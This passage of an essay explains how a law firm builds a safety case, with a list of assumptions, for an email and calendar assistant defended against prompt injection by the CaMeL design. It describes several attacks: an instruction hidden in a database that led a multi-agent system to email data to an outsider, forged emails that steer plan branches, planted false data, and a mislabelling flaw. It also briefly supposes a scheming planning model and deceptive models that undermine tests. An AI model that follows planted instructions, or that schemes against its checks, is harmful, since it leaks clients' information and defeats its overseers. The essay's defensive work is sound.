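$$\mathrm{calls}(u, d) \in \mathrm{Paths}(\mathrm{plan}(u)) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

The planning model writes the plan from *u* alone, before anyone opens the email, and the assistant's tool calls must follow one of the paths through that plan. The email can affect which path the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step. This is weaker than noninterference, which would require the assistant to do the same thing whatever the email contained, and so would rule out taking a meeting time from an email.

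According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), prompts from the user and the developer are trusted in CaMeL's threat model, as is the output of some tools but not others. At the law firm, the address book is trusted, but emails and calendar invitations are not. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, also assumes that the attacker knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. The firm should assume the same, because its lawyers make similar requests every day.

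CaMeL also treats the planning model as trusted. If that model were scheming, it could write a harmful plan, and the interpreter would carry it out as far as the policies allowed. The firm's defences against its own model are therefore the policies and the gate.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated settings that include email, calendars and banking. CaMeL's developers wrote that their design "effectively solves" it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, later extended the benchmark to multi-agent systems by dividing the tools among the agents, with email and the calendar assigned to different agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each model in each configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

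| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL in each agent and between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but that result depends on the attacks as much as on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, might have succeeded. Even zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, which would mean up to 40 successes if the firm received 10,000 hostile emails a year. The argument about how CaMeL works is a better reason to trust it than the test, which mainly checks that the software behaves as predicted. The test also covers only the protection of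 the plan, because the researchers ran it with no policies about data.

The protection makes the assistant less useful. On another benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If Ms Park's email says the meeting also needs a court interpreter, the assistant can't book one unless the plan already allowed for it. CaMeL also can't safely carry out a request such as "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the steps would come from the outsider.

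### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

An attacker who can't change the plan can still supply false data. An email forged in Ms Park's name could put the meeting at the wrong time, and the summary a lawyer reads could be wrong. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), planted data defeated all but the strictest of three CaMeL settings.

Foerster and colleagues describe a related attack, branch steering, in which false data makes the assistant follow a harmful path that the plan already contains. Suppose the lawyer writes, "If Ms Park can't come on Tuesday, cancel the room." Anyone who can forge an email from Ms Park can then cancel the room. Plans with more branches give an attacker more to choose from. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about four branches, compared with about 40 for agents that work through a screen. Policies also help less on a screen, because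 a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each with its own CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents to handle the hidden text treated it as data. The coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treats requests as trusted and so emailed the data to the outside address.

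They also prove that this weakness is general. If an agent can read untrusted data and ask another agent to do something that depends on it, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted data, which CaMeL is meant to prevent. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and has the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. This works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, but extending it to agents that talk to each other freely is an open problem.

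CaMeL's policies also judge one tool call at a time. The firm might want a rule that whenever the assistant cancels a meeting, it later tells the people invited. Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules before the plan runs, by translating it into a model of its possible paths and testing a formula such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{cancelled} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{notified}),$$

which means that on every path, a cancellation is always followed at some point by a notification. If the check fails, the planning model receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. The method over-approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

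Finally, the interpreter itself can track labels incorrectly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one such flaw, which other researchers found. If a program chooses between two recipients based on an email's contents, the interpreter may still label the chosen recipient as trusted. An author who knows of this flaw can't simply assume in a safety case that the labels are right.

### The list

The firm claims that during the next three months, no outsider will use an email, attachment or invitation to get the assistant to send client information to someone who isn't allowed to read it, or to change the calendar in a way the lawyer's request didn't provide for. The claim doesn't cover false meeting times or misleading summaries, because CaMeL doesn't prevent them. Under the firm's main policy, the assistant sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into it.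 All the figures in the table are invented.

| Part | Assumption | Evidence | Person responsible | Signal that it is false | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Outsiders can write any email, attachment or invitation, but can't change lawyers' requests, the assistant's instructions or its tool descriptions | Testers with outside accounts failed to change any of them in two weeks | Head of security | The instructions differ from the approved copy, or a request has no matching login | Stop all assistants and restore the approved copy |
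| Attacker | Only the client reads mail sent to an approved client address | Staff confirmed each address by phone | Lawyer in charge of the case | The client reports a break-in, or mail from the address fails a sender check | Block the address and review what it received |
| User | At most 1 request in 1,000 contains ten or more consecutive words from an email | One match in 5,000 trial requests | Office manager | The monthly rate exceeds the limit | Hold every matching request until the lawyer retypes it |
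| User | No lawyer can give an outsider permission to read a file without a colleague's approval | The system rejected all 50 attempts by a test account | Records manager | The log shows a new reader with one approver | Remove the reader and stop outgoing mail on that case |
| Other agents | No other agent can submit a request to the assistant | Test requests from the firm's other agents all failed | IT manager | A request arrives from a program's account | Reject it and suspend the account |
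| Software | The supplier runs the planning model that the firm tested | The version number matches, and 200 standard requests produce acceptable plans | IT manager | The version changes, or a daily sample produces an unacceptable plan | Let the assistant only draft until the firm repeats its tests |
| Software | No plan chooses a recipient according to what an email says | A program that inspects plans caught all 40 planted violations | Lead developer | A weekly planted violation gets through | Stop outgoing mail and repair the program |
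| Software | Fewer than 3 in 1,000 client files list a reader who should not be there | A clerk found no errors in 1,000 files | Records manager | A monthly sample contains an error | Keep that case's files inside the firm until someone has checked them |
| Network | The assistant's computer can reach only the mail server, calendar, document store and model supplier | Attempts to reach other addresses failed | Network engineer | An hourly test reaches an outside address | Shut the computer down automatically |

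In the row about choosing recipients, the firm deals with the interpreter's known flaw by forbidding the plans that trigger it, rather than assuming that the labels are always right. No row limits the number of hostile emails, because CaMeL's guarantee about the plan covers every possible email. The firm would need such a limit if its claim depended on a success rate.

A single event could make several rows false. Someone who stole an IT administrator's password might change the assistant's instructions, submit requests through a program's account and open the network. So the firm should not treat the rows as independent when estimating risk, and it should send the signals somewhere the administrator can't turn them off.

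Each row names one person because a signal sent to a whole department may get no response. Few AI developers are this specific in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Microsoft scored 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

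### Making a vague assumption testable

The row about copied words began as "Lawyers will use the assistant responsibly." Nobody could say what observation would show this to be false, so nobody could be responsible for checking it. To rewrite the row, the firm has to work out what the argument depends on the lawyers to do. CaMeL treats every request as trusted. If a lawyer pastes part of an email into her request, any instruction hidden in the pasted text becomes trusted too. The argument therefore depends on requests containing only the lawyer's own words.

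"Lawyers type every request themselves" is testable, but it would soon be false because people paste names and addresses. The final wording therefore counts only pasted passages of ten or more words. It also specifies a limit and a period, and software can measure it by comparing requests with recent emails.

The trial result supports the limit. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at most one match in 5,000 independent requests would be

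$$0.999^{5000} + 5000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{4999} \approx 0.04.$$

A rate above the limit would therefore have produced such a good result less than about 4% of the time. The result doesn't cover lawyers who did not take part or habits that develop later, so the office manager keeps measuring.

Once the software can find copied passages, it could hold those requests from the start, so the firm would have an enforced rule instead of an assumption about behaviour. Making the lawyer retype the passage is crude but useful, since she can't retype white text she can't see. The remaining risks are instructions shorter than ten words and visible ones that she retypes without thinking.

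### Keeping the list current

The table describes the firm on the day somebody wrote it. The firm can use an indicator, an expiry date or a review trigger to notice when a row needs attention.

An indicator is a measurement the firm takes while the assistant is in use, such as the monthly rate of copied passages. It needs a limit set in advance, because people who have come to depend on the assistant will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar requirement for models that needed its stronger safeguards. The company had to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk range.

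Some assumptions have no good indicator. A client may not notice for months that someone else is reading her mail. The firm can give such an assumption an expiry date, after which it no longer counts as support unless someone has checked it again. Suppose that an assumption which is true today becomes false at a constant average rate of *λ* times a year. The chance that it has become false after *T* years is

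$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

To keep this chance below *q*, the firm has to check at least every

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{\lambda}$$

years. Let *q* be 5%. If the supplier changes its model without notice twice a year on average, the assumption about the model expires after about nine days. If a client's mailbox falls into the wrong hands once every ten years on average, the assumption about that mailbox lasts about six months. With 100 such clients, though, the firm should expect ten hijacked mailboxes a year, so an expiry date chosen for one mailbox may be much too generous for all of them together.

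Nobody will repeat a full set of tests by hand every nine days, so the table has a daily automatic sample for the planning model. The formula also assumes that failures come at random, but an attacker who knows the schedule can wait until just after a check. The firm should therefore vary the timing of checks or monitor continuously where it can.

A trigger is an event that calls for a review whatever the date. The firm might list these:

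- The assistant gets a new tool, or starts working through the screen.
- Another agent gains access to the same calendar or files.
- Researchers publish an attack on CaMeL or a flaw in its interpreter.
- An incident occurs at another organisation that uses the same design.

Some developers already combine dates and triggers to schedule tests of a model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for specifying both a fixed interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for the frequency of their tests. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Such changes make assumptions about attackers go out of date.

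In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which software connects claims to current measurements and helps people revise the argument when something changes. Building on this proposal, Lee and colleagues describe a tool that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing and preserves the links between risks, safeguards and results. An outside assessor would use a second tool to check whether the evidence is authentic and the safeguards still work. A registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

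At the law firm, such a system would mark the assumption about the planning model as false as soon as the supplier's version number changed. It would then follow the links upwards and mark every claim that depends on that assumption as unsupported, including the top claim. The assistant would go back to drafting until somebody had repeated the tests. The software can work out which claims have lost their support, but people have to decide whether the rest of the argument is strong enough without them. The software also can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down. A dynamic safety case for OpenAI's isolated agents would have shown no warning in July 2026 if it had no indicator for messages left in the package repository.

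The registry can also record why an assumption changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell this from a legitimate change. If the office manager raises the limit for copied passages from 1 to 5 in 1,000, the record should show whether she had new evidence or found the old limit inconvenient.

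### Who asks for such lists?

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, who can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to define the threat actors that their security measures should protect against. When they justify accepting a model's risks, they also have to describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Each signal in the law firm's table is such a condition. The firm doesn't develop general-purpose models, so the Code would apply to its supplier.

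OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. This is probably why the framework provides for recording the conditions under which a justification may fail. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fines could encourage developers to state their assumptions vaguely, because a precise assumption with a deadline is easier to violate.

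Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly developers' frameworks state assumptions, but only the assumptions that "assurance processes" need in order to work. These processes are the measures meant to show that a model won't escape human control.

| Score | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

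Google DeepMind earned the best score for acknowledging that these measures depend on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, even though it did not list the assumptions each measure needs. Meta earned its 25% for recognising that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable.

These scores describe published policies and may not reflect what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues did not count other documents, such as reports on particular models, and they assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy than the one that took effect in February 2026. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. This criterion makes up 0.75% of the overall score (the product of the published weights), so a developer that listed every assumption perfectly would gain less than one percentage point over one that listed none.

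### Do long lists become paperwork?

A long list of assumptions can give false comfort, because people fill it in to satisfy a reviewer, copy it from one project to the next and stop reading it. OpenAI's September incident supports this objection, because a written rule about when to pause did not get the run stopped in time. Willison has a similar worry about CaMeL, because somebody has to write and maintain its policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

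A longer list is harder to keep true. If each row takes ten minutes a month to check, the firm's nine rows take an hour and a half, but 300 rows would take 50 hours. A small firm would not keep that up, and the important rows would be hard to find.

The firm can shorten its list by estimating how much risk each assumption adds, which is roughly the chance that it is false multiplied by the chance of harm if it is. If there is a 2% chance that someone hijacks a client's mailbox during the three months, and half of such hijackings lead to a leak, that adds 1%. If there is a 30% chance that the supplier changes the planning model, but this leads to a leak only once in 1,000 cases, that adds 0.03%. The mailbox therefore adds about 33 times as much risk, even though the change of model is far more likely. These figures would be guesses, but even rough ones help the firm decide which rows need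 a person's attention and which ones software can watch.

The firm can also drop any assumption from the list if its failure wouldn't change what anybody does. If an assumption is important but has no planned response, the firm has to find one or weaken its claim. Once software fully enforces a rule, as it might with copied passages, the firm can take the assumption off the list and make it a claim supported by evidence.

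None of this shows that the people named in the table will act. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, and the same is true of lists of assumptions. The firm can at least test its own list by making an assumption false on purpose. In a copy of the system without real client data, it could open a route to the internet or submit a request from another agent, then time how long the signal takes to appear and the person responsible takes to respond. If the network engineer doesn't answer the phone, the firm can't rely on that row of the table. NVIDIA's framework commits the company to regular safety drills for its emergency plans, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework the highest score of the twelve for handling incidents.
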